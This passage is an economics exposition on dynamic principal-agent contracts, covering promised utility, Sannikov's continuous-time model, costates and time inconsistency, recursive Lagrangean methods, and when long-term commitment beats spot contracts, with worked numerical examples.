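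In a lasting job, each period brings a new result to reward, and the agent's pay depends on many past results at once. With this utility function, the costs of independent risks add up. If β is 0.95 and the principal spreads every reward over the current period and all later ones, each result costs her 0.2 instead of 4. A success permanently raises pay from 100 to about 102, and a failure lowers it to about 98. Such small changes bother the agent very little, but they motivate him because they last. The calculation holds unless a run of failures has brought pay close to zero.

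A principal who uses spot contracts cannot spread the reward for a success over later months, because next month she would have no reason to pay for last month's success. An agent who cannot save also cannot spread a large bonus over time himself.

As β approaches one, the cost of risk in this example approaches zero. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, proved a related result without assuming that the principal can fully commit. If both sides are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium as close to efficient as one likes. These equilibria use "review strategies", in which the principal judges the agent's record over many periods, so they are not Markov perfect.

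### Lotteries and linear programming

The two-month job illustrates a difficulty in solving the one-period problem on a computer. Suppose a success is worth 100 and the employer enters February owing the employee 10. Under limited liability, she cannot motivate hard work unless he gets a rent of at least 20. Since she has promised only 10, she has to accept shirking, and she keeps 50 − 10 = 40.

She can do better by tossing a coin before he chooses his effort. On heads she offers the bonus of 40, which gives him a rent of 20 and leaves her 60. On tails she offers nothing and expects 50. The employee still expects 10, but she now expects 55. Without the coin, a small change in the promise can make her profit jump, and methods that improve a contract in small steps can miss the best one.

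*Computing Multi-Period, Information-Constrained Optima* (Phelan and Townsend, 1991) therefore lets the principal choose lotteries. For each promise w, she assigns a probability to every combination of effort, result, pay and next promise. The probabilities must add up to one, and given the effort, results must occur as often as the technology implies. The lottery must also satisfy promise-keeping and the incentive constraint. In the incentive constraint, the agent's payoff from a different effort â is found by multiplying the probability of each result by p(q | â)/p(q | a), which adjusts for how much more or less often that result would occur under â.

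Profit and every constraint are sums of these probabilities, each multiplied by a known number. If effort, results, pay and promises can each take only finitely many values, the problem is a linear programme, which computers solve reliably with standard methods. The computer solves one programme for each possible promise, updates v, and repeats.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Repeated Moral Hazard* computes an economy of this kind. The agent's effort a can be 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and the corresponding chances of producing 2 units instead of 1 are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75. The agent's utility from pay c and effort a is 2√c + 2√(1 − a). With 81 levels of pay and 100 possible promises, a single programme would have 64,800 probabilities to choose. The lecture instead divides each period into two problems. The first sets effort and the total reward for each result, and the second splits that reward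 between pay now and utility later. With β at 0.8, the calculation takes about ten seconds.

For a given promise, the principal earns more from the long-term contract than from a one-period contract repeated forever, but less than a principal who can see effort would earn. The agent also works harder than under the repeated one-period contract, except near the lowest possible promise. Current pay varies less with the result, because the principal delivers much of the reward and punishment through promised utility.

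Choosing an effort of 0.4 instead of 0.2 lowers the agent's utility by about 0.24 and raises his chance of the high output by 0.2, so he will choose 0.4 only if high output gives him about 1.2 more utility than low output. In a one-period contract, that much risk costs the principal about 0.086, or roughly 5% of average output. If she spreads each reward over all later periods, the cost falls to about 0.017. This assumes that she asks for the same effort in every period and that pay never reaches its limits.

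QuantEcon also simulates four agents for 80 periods with β = 0.95. All four start with the same promised utility, but their pay and promised utility diverge as their results differ. An agent whose promised utility reaches the top or bottom of the allowed range stays there. The lecture presents this as an illustration on a finite grid, not as a theorem about the long run.

### Promised utility in continuous time

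Sannikov, whose paper appeared in print in 2008, replaces the separate periods with continuous time. Output X follows

dX = a dt + σ dZ,

where a is the agent's effort and Z is a continuous random walk known as Brownian motion. The principal sees output but not how much of it came from effort. Both sides discount at the rate r, and W is the agent's promised utility, scaled so that a constant flow of utility is worth the same number as the flow. Its law of motion is

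dW = r(W − u(c) + h(a)) dt + rY(dX − a dt).

The first term is the promise-keeping constraint. The utility the principal owes the agent grows at the rate r, like a debt with interest, and falls as she delivers utility, which is u(c) from pay minus the disutility of effort h(a). The second term provides the incentives. If the agent works as intended, dX − a dt is luck and averages zero. If he works harder, each extra unit of output raises his promised utility by rY.

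The agent therefore chooses the effort that maximises Ya − h(a), so Y must equal h′(a), the marginal cost of the effort the principal wants. A larger Y would expose him to more risk than necessary. In Sannikov's numerical example, h(a) = 0.5a² + 0.4a and r = 0.1. To get an effort of 0.5, the principal has to set Y at 0.9, so every unit of unexpected output adds 0.09 to what she owes him.

Her highest profit F(W) then satisfies a single differential equation:

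rF(W) = max { r(a − c) + r(W − u(c) + h(a)) F′(W) + ½ r²Y²σ² F″(W) }.

The principal chooses effort and pay to maximise the sum of current profit and the effects of the expected change in W and of its randomness. The randomness is a cost because F″ is negative. Relative to current profit, this cost is proportional to r for a given F″, just as the cost of risk in the square-root example was proportional to 1 − β. *Golden parachutes under the threat of accidents* (2023) credits Sannikov with a way to turn two nested problems, the agent's choice of effort and the principal's choice of contract, into one standard control problem.

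Under the contract, the agent works until W reaches zero or an upper limit, W_gp, and then retires for good. If W reaches zero, the principal must never pay him again. If he had any chance of being paid later, he could wait for it without working, and the contract would be worth more than zero to him. Retirement at zero is the continuous-time version of leaving the employee idle after a January failure. It also harms the principal. When W is close to zero, she and the agent would both gain from a larger promise, so the contract depends on her commitment not to renegotiate.

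At W_gp, compensating the agent for effort and risk costs more than the effort is worth, so the principal pays him a constant amount and lets him stop working. This compensation becomes more expensive as his pay rises. With u(c) = √c, as in the numerical example, one more unit of utility costs about 0.4 in pay when he earns 0.04, but about 1.6 when he earns 0.64.

This second kind of retirement is less general than the first. In *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal-agent problem?* (2020), Possamaï and Touzi allow the two sides to discount at different rates and find that paid retirement is optimal only in some cases. An agent whose outside option is worth more than zero either retires above some threshold, as in Sannikov's solution, or never retires.

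### When the standard model backloads pay

Rewards for success are *backloaded* if they are larger late in the contract and *frontloaded* if they are larger early. Sannikov applies the terms to wages, which he calls backloaded when current pay is low compared with what the agent can expect later, so that W tends to rise. When W is low, the principal pays nothing, and this probationary period moves the agent away from the costly retirement at W = 0 as quickly as possible. More generally, W drifts toward values at which incentives are cheaper to provide.

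In the numerical example, W tends to rise to W_gp. An agent who starts with the largest promise that still lets the principal break even is more likely to end in paid retirement than at zero, even though he starts in the lower part of the range. In a group of such agents, average effort falls over time while incomes spread out.

Sannikov finds that pay becomes more backloaded when the agent has better outside options, because the principal wants to keep his promised utility away from the point where he would quit. Pay also becomes more backloaded when she can promote him, since he will accept lower pay now for the chance of a better job.

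An agent who expects his wages to rise whatever he produces, however, has no reason to work harder. Sannikov therefore compares how strongly current pay and promised utility respond to output. Better outside options push the contract towards short-term incentives, such as bonuses and piece rates, while the power to replace or promote the agent pushes it towards long-term ones. Sannikov cites Lazear's study of the company Safelite, where the productivity of car-window installers rose by 44% after piece rates replaced a system that had motivated them only through dismissal and promotion. Promotions and dismissals may have mattered too little there to motivate the workers on their own. Across the settings in the model, the agent works harder and the principal earns more when the best contract relies more on long-term incentives.

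## What is the costate, and what does Markov perfection do to it?

In the two-month job, January's work leaves nothing behind except a success or a failure. In other jobs, the work has lasting results. A salesman builds up a client base that brings in revenue for years, and the entrepreneur in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* opens approaches that may succeed later. How hard such an agent works today depends on what he expects to earn from the result later, and a principal with full commitment can choose that expectation.

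Suppose the salesman's client base has size x, starting at zero. Each unit brings in revenue of 1 a year on average, and he loses a fifth of the base every year. Effort e adds e units a year and costs him e²/2. The employer sees only the revenue, which depends partly on luck, and can pay him only a share s of it, between 0 and 1. Both are risk-neutral and discount the future at 5% a year.

A unit of clients gained today will bring in revenue worth 1/(0.05 + 0.20) = 4. If the employer always pays the salesman half the revenue, the unit is worth 2 to him. This value, p, is the *agent's costate*, the value to him of one more unit of the state he controls. He works until the disutility of gaining another unit equals its value to him, so e = p = 2.

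Each year he adds p units worth 4 each, and the employer keeps 4 − p of each. Her yearly gain is therefore p(4 − p), which is highest at p = 2. Her best plan is to pay him half of each unit's value, which earns her 4 a year, or 80 in present value.

Economists also use "costate" for the promise multiplier, the principal's marginal cost of owing the agent more. In the sales job she owes him a value p per unit of clients, so the multiplier is her cost of raising p by one. With a base of x, she would owe him one more on each of the x units he has already built. She would gain nothing from the extra effort, because p = 2 is already the best value for new work, so the multiplier is x. It starts at zero and approaches 10 as the base grows, while the agent's costate stays at 2.

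### The leader's problem, step by step

Mino (2001), in *On Time Consistency in Stackelberg Differential Games*, sets out the general version, in which a leader announces a plan and a follower responds. The leader announces the whole path of her policy z. The follower takes the path as given and chooses his action c. His payoff at each moment is u(x, c, z), and the state x changes at the rate g(x, c, z). With subscripts for derivatives and ρ for the discount rate, his best response satisfies

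u_c + p · g_c = 0, and

dp/dt = p(ρ − g_x) − u_x.

The first equation balances the immediate cost of his action against its effect on the state, valued at p. In the sales job it reduces to e = p. The second gives the change in p over time, which in the sales job is dp/dt = 0.25p − s.

The client base x starts at a known value and then depends on past effort. The costate p equals the discounted sum of the shares still to come, so it has no known starting value, and the employer's later pay determines what it is today.

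The leader has to respect both of the follower's equations, so p becomes a second state variable in her problem, next to x. Let V(x, p) be the most she can earn from a given pair. She inherits the first x, but her choice of plan determines the first p, and she picks the value at which V is highest. That gives

μ₀ = V_p(x₀, p₀) = 0,

where μ is her marginal gain from a higher p. The promise multiplier is the same number with its sign reversed, because it measures a cost.

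From then on she must deliver the p she has promised, and μ generally moves away from zero. If she re-optimises later, she can choose p afresh, and she again picks the value at which μ is zero. Her new plan differs from the old one unless μ was already zero, so the original plan is time-inconsistent.

Suppose the employer reconsiders when the base has reached 10. Under the old plan, her half of the existing clients' value is 20, and she expects 80 from future work. If she can choose again, her best new plan is to pay nothing for about four and a half years and then return to paying half. The salesman's costate immediately drops from 2 to about 0.66. His effort drops with it, then recovers as payment approaches. But because she pays him nothing on the old clients in the meantime, her total rises from 100 to about 110.

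The two-month job has the same reset, although the promise there is the employee's total utility. When a success is worth 100, the first promise is 20, and the employer cannot gain by raising or lowering it. After a success in January she owes him 40, and each unit of that promise reduces her profit by one unit, so the multiplier is 1. After a failure she owes him nothing. If she can toss a coin, as in the example with a promise of 10, each unit she added to the promise would raise her profit by half a unit, so the multiplier is −½. A fresh start in February would return the promise to 20 in both cases.

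Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, brought the problem into economics with examples of government policy. Once an inventor has made a discovery, the efficient policy is to give no patent protection, just as the employer would like to stop paying for clients she already has. In another example, the government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but people build there because they know it will then put up dams to protect them. Here the government errs by being too generous later, like the employer who restores incentives after a January failure.

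### When the agent has to be persuaded to join

The multiplier starts at zero only if the principal is free to choose the first promise. If she would like to promise less but the agent would then take his alternative job, the multiplier starts above zero.

With the utility function 2√c from the previous section, an agent who earns 100 needs 10 more in pay to gain one unit of utility. If his alternative forces the principal to start his pay at 100, the promise multiplier starts at 10. When she spreads each reward over all later periods with β = 0.95, each success raises the multiplier by 0.1 and each failure lowers it by 0.1. Once he has had ten more successes than failures, the multiplier is 11 and she pays him 121.

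A new long-term contract at that point would return the multiplier to 10 and the agent's pay to 100, which the principal would like. After ten more failures than successes, the old contract pays the agent 81, so the agent, rather than the principal, would like a new one. Re-optimising therefore resets the multiplier to its starting value, which is zero only if the principal could choose the first promise freely.

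### Carrying the multiplier instead of the promise

In the recursive problem of the previous section, the promise multiplier is −v′(w), minus the slope of the principal's value function. If each slope corresponds to exactly one promise, the principal can track the slope instead of the promise.

Marcet and Marimon (2009), in *Recursive Contracts*, turn this idea into a general method. Standard dynamic programming assumes that only the past limits what a planner can do now, so its one-period equation fails when promises make today's constraints include future choices. Their method puts a multiplier on every such constraint and carries the multipliers forward as a new state variable, which weights the agent's utility in the principal's objective. In each period the principal chooses actions to maximise the weighted sum, while the multipliers take the values that minimise it. The published version,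 Marcet and Marimon (2019), describes the new variable as a summary of earlier commitments.

How the weight moves depends on the constraint. When several partners share risks and each may leave at any time, the weight of a partner who would otherwise leave rises permanently by the multiplier on his constraint. He then consumes more in that period and later ones, which spreads the reward for staying over time. If a constraint links only today and tomorrow, as when a household decides how much to save, the latest multiplier replaces the earlier one. A government that re-optimises sets the multiplier it inherits to zero.

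Marcet and Marimon also show that a committed planner who is given the chance to choose again should solve the original problem with the updated weights. She would continue with her plan only if she used those weights, but their result doesn't give her a reason to use them.

Kydland and Prescott had already developed a recursive method for plans of this kind in *Dynamic Optimal Taxation*. It recursively determines both the value function and the set of choices open to the planner. Methods based on promised utility must also determine which utilities can be promised, because the principal cannot promise a utility that no later pay could deliver.

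### Mele's version for hidden effort

Marcet and Marimon's 2009 draft covers only cases without private information. Mele (2011), in *Repeated Moral Hazard and Recursive Lagrangeans*, extends the method to hidden effort. Mele assumes that the first-order approach is valid, as the previous section did for the best contract's conditions. This approach replaces the incentive constraint with a single equation that sets the marginal cost of effort equal to the marginal gain in expected future utility.

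Let λ be the multiplier on that equation, which measures what it costs the principal to make the effort worthwhile for the agent. Let φ be the weight on his utility. At the start φ equals γ, the multiplier on the requirement that he accept the contract. After a result q, which occurs with probability π(q | a), the weight becomes

φ′(q) = φ + λ · πₐ(q | a)/π(q | a).

The principal therefore gives the agent more weight after a good result and less after a bad one. The best pay c satisfies 1/u′(c) = φ, where φ is this weight. In the square-root example, φ = √c, and it rises from 10 to 10.1 after a good result or falls to 9.9 after a bad one.

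If the agent works as intended, the ratio averages zero over the possible results, so the expected weight next period equals the weight now. Since the weight is 1/u′(c), this is Rogerson's condition again. Mele also uses it to show that, in the long run, the weight converges to zero with probability one and the agent's pay falls towards its lower bound. Thomas and Worrall had found this earlier, and economists call it immiseration. The average weight can still stay constant because a shrinking share of agents have ever larger weights.

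Mele computes a contract by approximating effort, pay, λ and both parties' future payoffs as smooth functions of φ, then solving for the coefficients that satisfy the first-order conditions at every point on a grid of φ values. Mele's program solved a model with hidden effort and hidden savings in about 20 seconds, compared with 15 hours for an earlier program by Abraham and Pavoni.

Only part of that gain comes from replacing promises with weights. Mele's program is also faster because it solves a set of equations directly, whereas the earlier one repeatedly improved a guess for the value function. With one agent and no lasting state, the utilities that a principal can promise form a single interval, which is easy to find. The weights help most when there are several agents or several lasting states, because the set of possible promises is then very hard to compute. When savings are hidden,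 no known conditions guarantee that the first-order approach gives the right solution, so Mele checks afterwards that the agent would not prefer to deviate.

The two-month job shows where the method can fail. If a success is worth 100, an employer who owes w of 20 or more in February earns 80 − w. Her profit falls one-for-one with w, so the multiplier is 1 whether she owes 20 or 40. But January's incentives depend on her owing 40, so an employer who carried only the multiplier into February would not know which promise to keep.

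Cole and Kubler (2011), in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, say that the multiplier captures implicit earlier promises. This works only if the principal can work back from the slope to the promise. On a straight stretch like this one, many promises share the same slope, and Cole and Kubler extend the method to such cases. At a promise of exactly 20 the problem is reversed, because the slope jumps from +½ to −1 and many multipliers fit the same promise. Marimon and Werner (2021), in *The envelope theorem, Euler and Bellman equations, without differentiability*, extend the theory to value functions with such kinks. Mele guards against errors of this kind by imposing all the original constraints on the solution.

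### What Markov perfection takes from the principal

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, the salesman still looks ahead, and his clients still have a value to him. But he expects the employer's later offers to depend only on the state, so his costate is a function p(x), and nothing she announces can change it. Taking this function as given, she chooses the current share s to maximise

(1 − s)x + V′(x)[p(x) − 0.2x],

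where V′(x) is the value to her of a larger client base. The share appears only in the first term. Paying him costs her money now and has no effect on p(x), so she pays nothing, however large the base is. He foresees this, his costate is zero, and he never looks for a client. She earns nothing, and the value of dynamic commitment is the whole 80, if shares of revenue are the only pay she can offer.

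Karp and Lee (2000), in *Time-Consistent Policies*, distinguish three ways in which policy affects an agent's decision: past policy has changed the state he is in, current policy may affect him directly, and he responds to the policy he expects later. Under Markov perfection, the principal can use only the first two. The agent still forms expectations about later policy, but she can no longer choose them. She can change his costate only by changing the state x, and the costate then follows the function p(x).

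Kydland and Prescott show what drops out in a problem with two periods. In the notation of a principal and an agent, she chooses pay z₁ and z₂, he responds with actions a₁ and a₂, and her payoff is S. With commitment, the best z₂ satisfies

∂S/∂z₂ + (∂S/∂a₂)(∂a₂/∂z₂) + (∂a₁/∂z₂)[∂S/∂a₁ + (∂S/∂a₂)(∂a₂/∂a₁)] = 0.

The last term is the effect of later pay on the earlier action. A principal who chooses z₂ in the second period leaves it out, because the agent has already chosen a₁. She loses nothing by omitting it if later pay doesn't affect the earlier action, or if the earlier action doesn't affect her payoff.

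Without a final period, one cannot find the policymaker's choice by working backwards. Kydland and Prescott instead suppose that everyone expects later policy to follow some rule that depends only on the state, and ask which policy is best now. The rule is consistent if following it now is best when everyone expects it to apply later. They stress that a policymaker who follows such a rule takes the entire future into account. But nothing makes a later policymaker consider how the expectation of her choices affected people's earlier decisions.

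### When the principal loses nothing

The reset argument assumes that the leader can choose the follower's first costate. Xie (1997), in *On Time Inconsistency*, questions this assumption with a model of taxation. A household produces Ak from its capital k, pays a share τ in tax and consumes c. The government spends the tax on a public good g, and the household's utility is ln c + ln g. With q for the household's costate and ρ for the discount rate, the household's conditions imply that

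d(qk)/dt = ρqk − 1.

The household's best plan also requires the discounted value of its capital, qk · e^(−ρt), to approach zero over time. Only the solution qk = 1/ρ does this, so q = 1/(ρk), which does not depend on the tax rate. A higher future tax reduces the return on saving, but it also makes the household poorer later, which gives it a reason to save more. With logarithmic utility the two effects cancel, and the household always consumes ρk.

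The government therefore cannot change the first costate, so there is no basis for requiring that costate's multiplier to start at zero. The government's best tax rate is ρ/(2A) forever. If the household discounts at ρ = 5% and capital produces A = 10% a year, the rate is 25%, and a government that reconsidered at any later date would choose 25% again. Xie points out that earlier work on taxation, including a well-known analysis by Chamley, had simply imposed the zero condition, and that the finding of time inconsistency depended on it.

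Xie calls such a costate non-controllable and shows that, with utility U(c) and output f(k), it is sufficient that f(k) · U′(ρf(k)/f′(k)) is the same for every k. Mino states the general idea that the leader's plan is time-consistent if the follower's value is the sum of a part that depends only on the state and a part that depends only on the leader's policy. Later policy can then make the follower better or worse off, but it cannot change what an extra unit of the state is worth to him.

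Mino disagrees with Karp and Lee about how often this happens. Mino calls the condition restrictive, since even a model with one state variable needs special functions to satisfy it. Karp and Lee think it holds more generally than economists believe, because a government can choose the form of its tax as well as the rate. For a wide class of utility and production functions, they construct a tax schedule, often non-linear, that makes the plan time-consistent. The household regards such a tax as a fixed deduction from its future utility, regardless of its wealth.

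The two positions are compatible, because Mino takes the form of the policy as given, while Karp and Lee design it. But their design does not help a principal who wants to motivate an agent. If later pay adds the same amount to the salesman's utility however many clients he has, as a flat pension would, it gives him no reason to look for clients. Paying him for his clients raises the value of each one to him, which makes his costate controllable. So in the sales job, the condition holds only for promises that do not motivate him to work.

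A single agent also raises a difficulty that small taxpayers do not. Each household in these models takes the path of taxes as given, because its own savings are too small to affect it. But a salesman who deals with one employer knows that a larger client base may change what she offers him next. Even if her plan is time-consistent in Mino's sense, he may behave differently once her offers follow a rule that depends on his clients. This problem does not arise if the rule is constant, like Xie's tax rate. Karp and Lee also find that time consistency along the planned path is not enough for Markov perfection, since the government might want to change its plan if the state left that path. In the plans they show to be Markov perfect, the adjustable part of the tax is also constant over time.

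## When is commitment worth nothing?

Xie's government loses nothing by re-optimising because its later taxes cannot change what the household does today. An agent's choices today do depend on later pay, so commitment is worthless to a principal only if she can get the same work at the same cost without committing.

The simplest case is when the employer can sell the employee the job. In the two-month job, with a success worth 100, suppose the employee is risk-neutral, has money of his own and is not protected by limited liability. At the start of each month, the employer charges him a fee of 80 and lets him keep whatever the work brings in. He works hard because that leaves him with 100 − 80 − 20 = 0, while shirking leaves him with 50 − 80 = −30 on average. The employer collects the whole surplus of 160 over the two months, so no promise about February could earn her more. When pay could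 not be negative, the best long contract earned her 140.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), calls this a "franchise contract" and adds that one can also think of the agent as buying the project.

Renting the business to the worker is no longer equivalent to selling it to him if his work has lasting results. In the sales job, a salesman who owns the business gets the full value of 4 from each unit of clients. He then adds 4 units a year at an effort cost of 8, so the business is worth (16 − 8)/0.05 = 160 to him, and the employer can charge him that much. This is twice the 80 she earned by committing to pay him half the revenue. But if she rents him the business for short terms, she sets each new fee after seeing how many clients he has. She raises it until he is no better off staying than leaving, however many clients he has. If she resets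 the fee continuously, an extra client is worth nothing to him, and he stops looking for clients. She therefore has to commit to giving up ownership for good.

### Three ways to deliver a reward later

A risk-averse agent will not pay full price for a risky project, so the principal has to give him incentives while limiting his risk. If she can commit, she does this by spreading each reward over time.

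The agent from the earlier example has utility 2√c and works only if success gives him at least 8 more units of utility than failure. His job now lasts four months, and only his January effort is hidden from the employer. From February on, he could earn 100 a month elsewhere. There is no discounting or interest. Under full commitment, the employer pays him 110.25 in each of the four months if he succeeds and 90.25 if he fails. As before, the risk then costs her 1 instead of 4.

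Neither side would stick to this contract voluntarily. The employer would rather pay the going rate of 100 from February on after a success, and the agent would rather leave and earn 100 elsewhere after a failure.

Malcomson and Spinnewyn showed in *The Multiperiod Principal-Agent Problem* (1988) that efficient contracting does not need long-term commitment from the principal if moral hazard is the only problem. In the example, she can pay the rest of the reward at once instead of promising to pay it later. After a success she owes the agent 10.25 above the going rate in each of three later months, so she adds 30.75 to his January pay, bringing it to 141. He saves the extra 30.75 and still spends 110.25 every month.

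The agent's side also requires that a short-term contract can punish him enough. After a failure, January's pay has to fall to 61. The agent borrows 29.25 to spend 90.25 that month, and repays 9.75 in each later month out of his pay of 100. If January's pay could not go as low as 61, part of the punishment would have to come later, and the agent would have to commit to staying. Stole (2017), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, describes Malcomson and Spinnewyn's result as replacing a long-term contract with a sequence of loan contracts.

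Salanie and Rey (1990) show that "short-term" contracts can achieve the long-term optimum without giving the agent access to credit. Unlike a spot contract, each contract covers two periods, and the parties replace it with a new two-period contract before the second period begins.

In the example, the contract for January and February pays 110.25 in January after a success and sets February's pay at 132.25. February's pay gives the agent 23 units of utility, and he expects another 20 from ordinary pay in each of March and April. The total is 63, the same as he would get from three months at 110.25. In February, the employer offers to pay 110.25 that month and 121 in March instead. The agent still expects 63 units, so he accepts. In March, they replace the 121 with 110.25 in both March and April. After a failure, the contract sets February's pay at 72.25, and they raise it to 90.25 in return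 for lower pay in March.

The agent never receives the 132.25. It determines what he can insist on in February, and so serves the same purpose as promised utility. The employer is willing to renegotiate because spreading the reward over three months saves her 1.5. Each side is bound only one month ahead, but they can carry a reward forward for as long as they like by renewing the contract.

This explains the theorem's conditions. Salanie and Rey assume that transfers are not too limited, because the next period's payment must be able to deliver whatever utility the agent has earned. They also assume conflicting objectives, meaning that one side can gain only at the other's expense. Otherwise, both might want to change the promised utility when they renegotiate. Finally, they rule out relevant private information at the contracting dates, because the employer has to know what the agent would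 accept in place of the old terms.

| Arrangement | January pay after success | January pay after failure | Cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 110.25 | 90.25 | 1 |
| Two-month contracts, renegotiated each month | 110.25 | 90.25 | 1 |
| Spot contracts, agent can save and borrow | 141 | 61 | 1 |
| Spot contracts, agent can save but not borrow | 141 | 64 | 2.5 |
| Spot contracts, agent can do neither | 144 | 64 | 4 |

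The value of dynamic commitment is what the employer saves with full commitment instead of spot contracts, so it is 3 in the last row even though two-month contracts would save her the same amount. Salanie and Rey note that spot contracting is generally less efficient than long-term contracting. Their theorem shows that the employer does not need to bind herself far into the future, but she may still need to bind herself for a shorter period.

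In the rows with credit, the employer gains nothing from committing to future pay because the agent can get commitment elsewhere. His bank has to return his deposit, and a court has to make him repay his loan.

### Why the agent's bank can be enough

The theorem that fits spot contracts most closely is in *Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships* (Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1990). In Stole's account, it requires that the contract can use all public information, that the agent has perfect access to credit, and that both sides know the technology and each other's preferences whenever they contract again. It also requires the frontier of payoffs to slope downwards, so that the principal can always earn more by giving the agent less.

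In outline, the proof starts from the best long-term contract. Suppose that after some history both sides could gain by replacing the rest of it. Because the frontier slopes down, the principal could adjust the replacement to give the agent exactly what the old contract promised him and keep the entire gain herself. By Sannikov's argument about promised utility, the original contract could not then have been the best one.

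After every history, then, the rest of the best contract is efficient, and the two sides could just as well sign it at that point. A new contract would differ only in how it divided the gains, because the old one may still reward or punish the agent for earlier results. The agent can make up the difference by saving at a bank after good results and borrowing from it after bad ones. Each new contract therefore needs to cover only the work still to come, given his current wealth.

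The frontier slopes down if the agent's utility is additively separable over time and has no lower bound. The principal can then lower the agent's utility by one unit after every result, and he works just as hard because the difference between results is unchanged. Suppose the agent's utility is twice the square root of his pay, and the principal pays 144 for a success and 64 for a failure, which gives him 24 and 16 units. If she lowers these to 23 and 15, she pays 132.25 and 56.25, and saves 9.75 on average when the two results are equally likely. With this utility function she can keep doing this only until the pay for failure reaches zero, so the argument can fail when pay is low.

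Credit also lets a risk-averse agent come close to buying the project. According to Stole, Fudenberg and colleagues construct short-term contracts under which the agent saves in the early periods, then uses the savings to smooth his income. As he becomes more patient, he is willing to bear the project's full risk, and the outcome approaches what the two sides would reach if the principal could see his effort. The cost of that risk shrinks for the same reason as when the principal spreads the rewards herself.

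The need to smooth consumption can make contract length matter even when the parties have perfect information. *Long-Term Relationships Governed by Short-Term Contracts* (Crawford 1986) models two such parties deciding how much to invest in their relationship. Contract length affects their investment only if they rely on each other to smooth consumption and the efficient plan consists mainly of investments whose cost they cannot recover. Crawford finds that short-term contracts then tend to make them invest too little, though not always.

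### What commitment buys when a condition fails

Chiappori, Macho, Rey and colleagues (1994) show in *Repeated Moral Hazard* that spot contracts can achieve the long-term optimum only if that optimum is renegotiation-proof and the spot contracts smooth the agent's consumption efficiently. If the optimum is not renegotiation-proof, the best long-term contract contains terms that both sides would later want to drop, so they would never agree to them in a new spot contract. When smoothing is inefficient, the agent's spending varies too much with his latest result.

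The table applies this test to the examples, except that the third column covers any means of carrying rewards forward. A risk-neutral agent may need such a means even though he does not need smoothing.

| What is missing | Is the best long contract renegotiation-proof? | Can spot contracts carry its rewards forward? | What full commitment gains the employer over spot contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
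| Nothing: the four-month job with credit | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Credit | Yes | No | 3 |
| Money to pay a fine, success worth 70 | Yes | No | 10 |
| Money to pay a fine, success worth 100 | No | No | 20 |
| Savings that the employer can see | No | No | Effort above the minimum, in most cases |
| Knowledge of the agent's cost | No | No | 2.5 |

The two rows on fines come from the two-month job, with bonuses of zero allowed. When a success is worth 70, the employer needs a way to reward January's success in February. Suppose the employee can save, the employer can see his savings, and limited liability means only that he cannot pay money he does not have. She pays him 40 in cash for a January success and he keeps it. In February she offers him 20 for a success and charges him 20 for a failure. He expects zero whether he works, shirks or turns her down, so he is willing to work. She keeps 30 in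 January and 50 in February, for the same total of 80 she would earn under full commitment. The employee's savings act as a bond, so she can motivate him in February without paying him more than the cost of his effort.

The same bond does not help when a success is worth 100. After a January failure the employee has no money to put up, but the employer still restores his incentives with a bonus of 40, so she is left with 120, the same as without the bond. The gain from commitment in this case comes from a threat that both sides would like to cancel, and the bond does not stop them from canceling it.

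### Savings that the employer cannot see

Credit helps the employer smooth the agent's consumption, but it can also destroy his incentives if she cannot see how much he has saved. Suppose the agent's February effort is hidden too. Working lowers his utility by 2 units and raises his chance of success from one quarter to one half, and February's pay is 144 for a success and 64 for a failure. Success gives him 8 more units of utility than failure, which is just enough to make him work.

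If he works, an extra unit of money in February is worth on average ½(1/12 + 1/8), or about 0.104. If he shirks, he will probably get the low pay, and an extra unit is worth about 0.115. Suppose he has saved the right amount for someone who plans to work, so that an extra unit is worth 0.104 to him in January too. He could save one more unit and shirk in February. Shirking alone leaves him no worse off, because he was indifferent between working and shirking, and the extra saving gains him about 0.01, so he prefers this plan to working.

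With full commitment, the employer can prevent it by making success worth 9 more units than failure instead of 8. This raises the average payment from 104 to about 105.06 but makes shirking clearly worse than working. Without full commitment, she would want to undo the increase in February, because the agent has already saved by then, and an agent who saved the expected amount would work for the smaller reward. She would offer to go back to 144 and 64, and he would accept. He can foresee this in January.

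Chiappori and colleagues find that when repetition creates hidden information of this kind, the best renegotiation-proof contract induces only the minimum effort unless it involves random savings. If the agent's savings are random, the employer cannot tailor her February offer to a known amount of wealth, so she can no longer be sure that she is removing only unnecessary incentives.

Bisin and Rampini (2006) nevertheless place Fudenberg and colleagues among studies of hidden borrowing and lending. Hidden borrowing and lending is compatible with the condition that both sides know each other's preferences if wealth does not affect how the agent responds to incentives. For example, suppose that his utility is −e^(−rc), where c is his spending minus the monetary cost of his effort. In the last month, extra savings of s multiply his utility from every outcome by e^(−rs), so his ranking of the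 options stays the same. By Maskin and Tirole's test, his savings are not part of the payoff-relevant state then, so it does no harm that the employer cannot see them. With the square-root function, a richer agent needs larger bonuses to make him work, so it matters that his savings are hidden.

### Knowledge that only the agent has

An agent may also know more than the principal about his own ability. Suppose a task is worth 25 to an employer in each of two months. It costs the employee either 10 or 20 a month, with equal probability, and only he knows which. He is risk-neutral, so he gains nothing from smoother pay, and the employer can see whether he does the task, so his effort is not hidden.

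Under full commitment, the principal offers 10 each month and never more. A low-cost employee accepts and a high-cost employee refuses, so the principal earns ½ × 15 = 7.5 a month, or 15 in total.

With spot contracts, a low-cost employee has a reason to refuse 10 in January. If only the low-cost type would accept, accepting reveals his cost, and the employer offers him 10 again in February, which leaves him no gain. Refusing would convince her that his cost is high, so she would offer 20 in February and he would gain 10. Her best plan is to offer 20 in January and 10 in February. Both types accept the January offer, so she learns nothing about the employee's cost. This plan earns her 5 + 7.5 = 12.5, so commitment is worth 2.5.

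Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Good performance today leads to tougher terms tomorrow, so the agent holds back. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, study it when effort is also hidden. The principal sees the agent's performance, such as cost or profit, which depends on both his ability and his effort. She then revises the incentive scheme for the second period, and he is free to quit.

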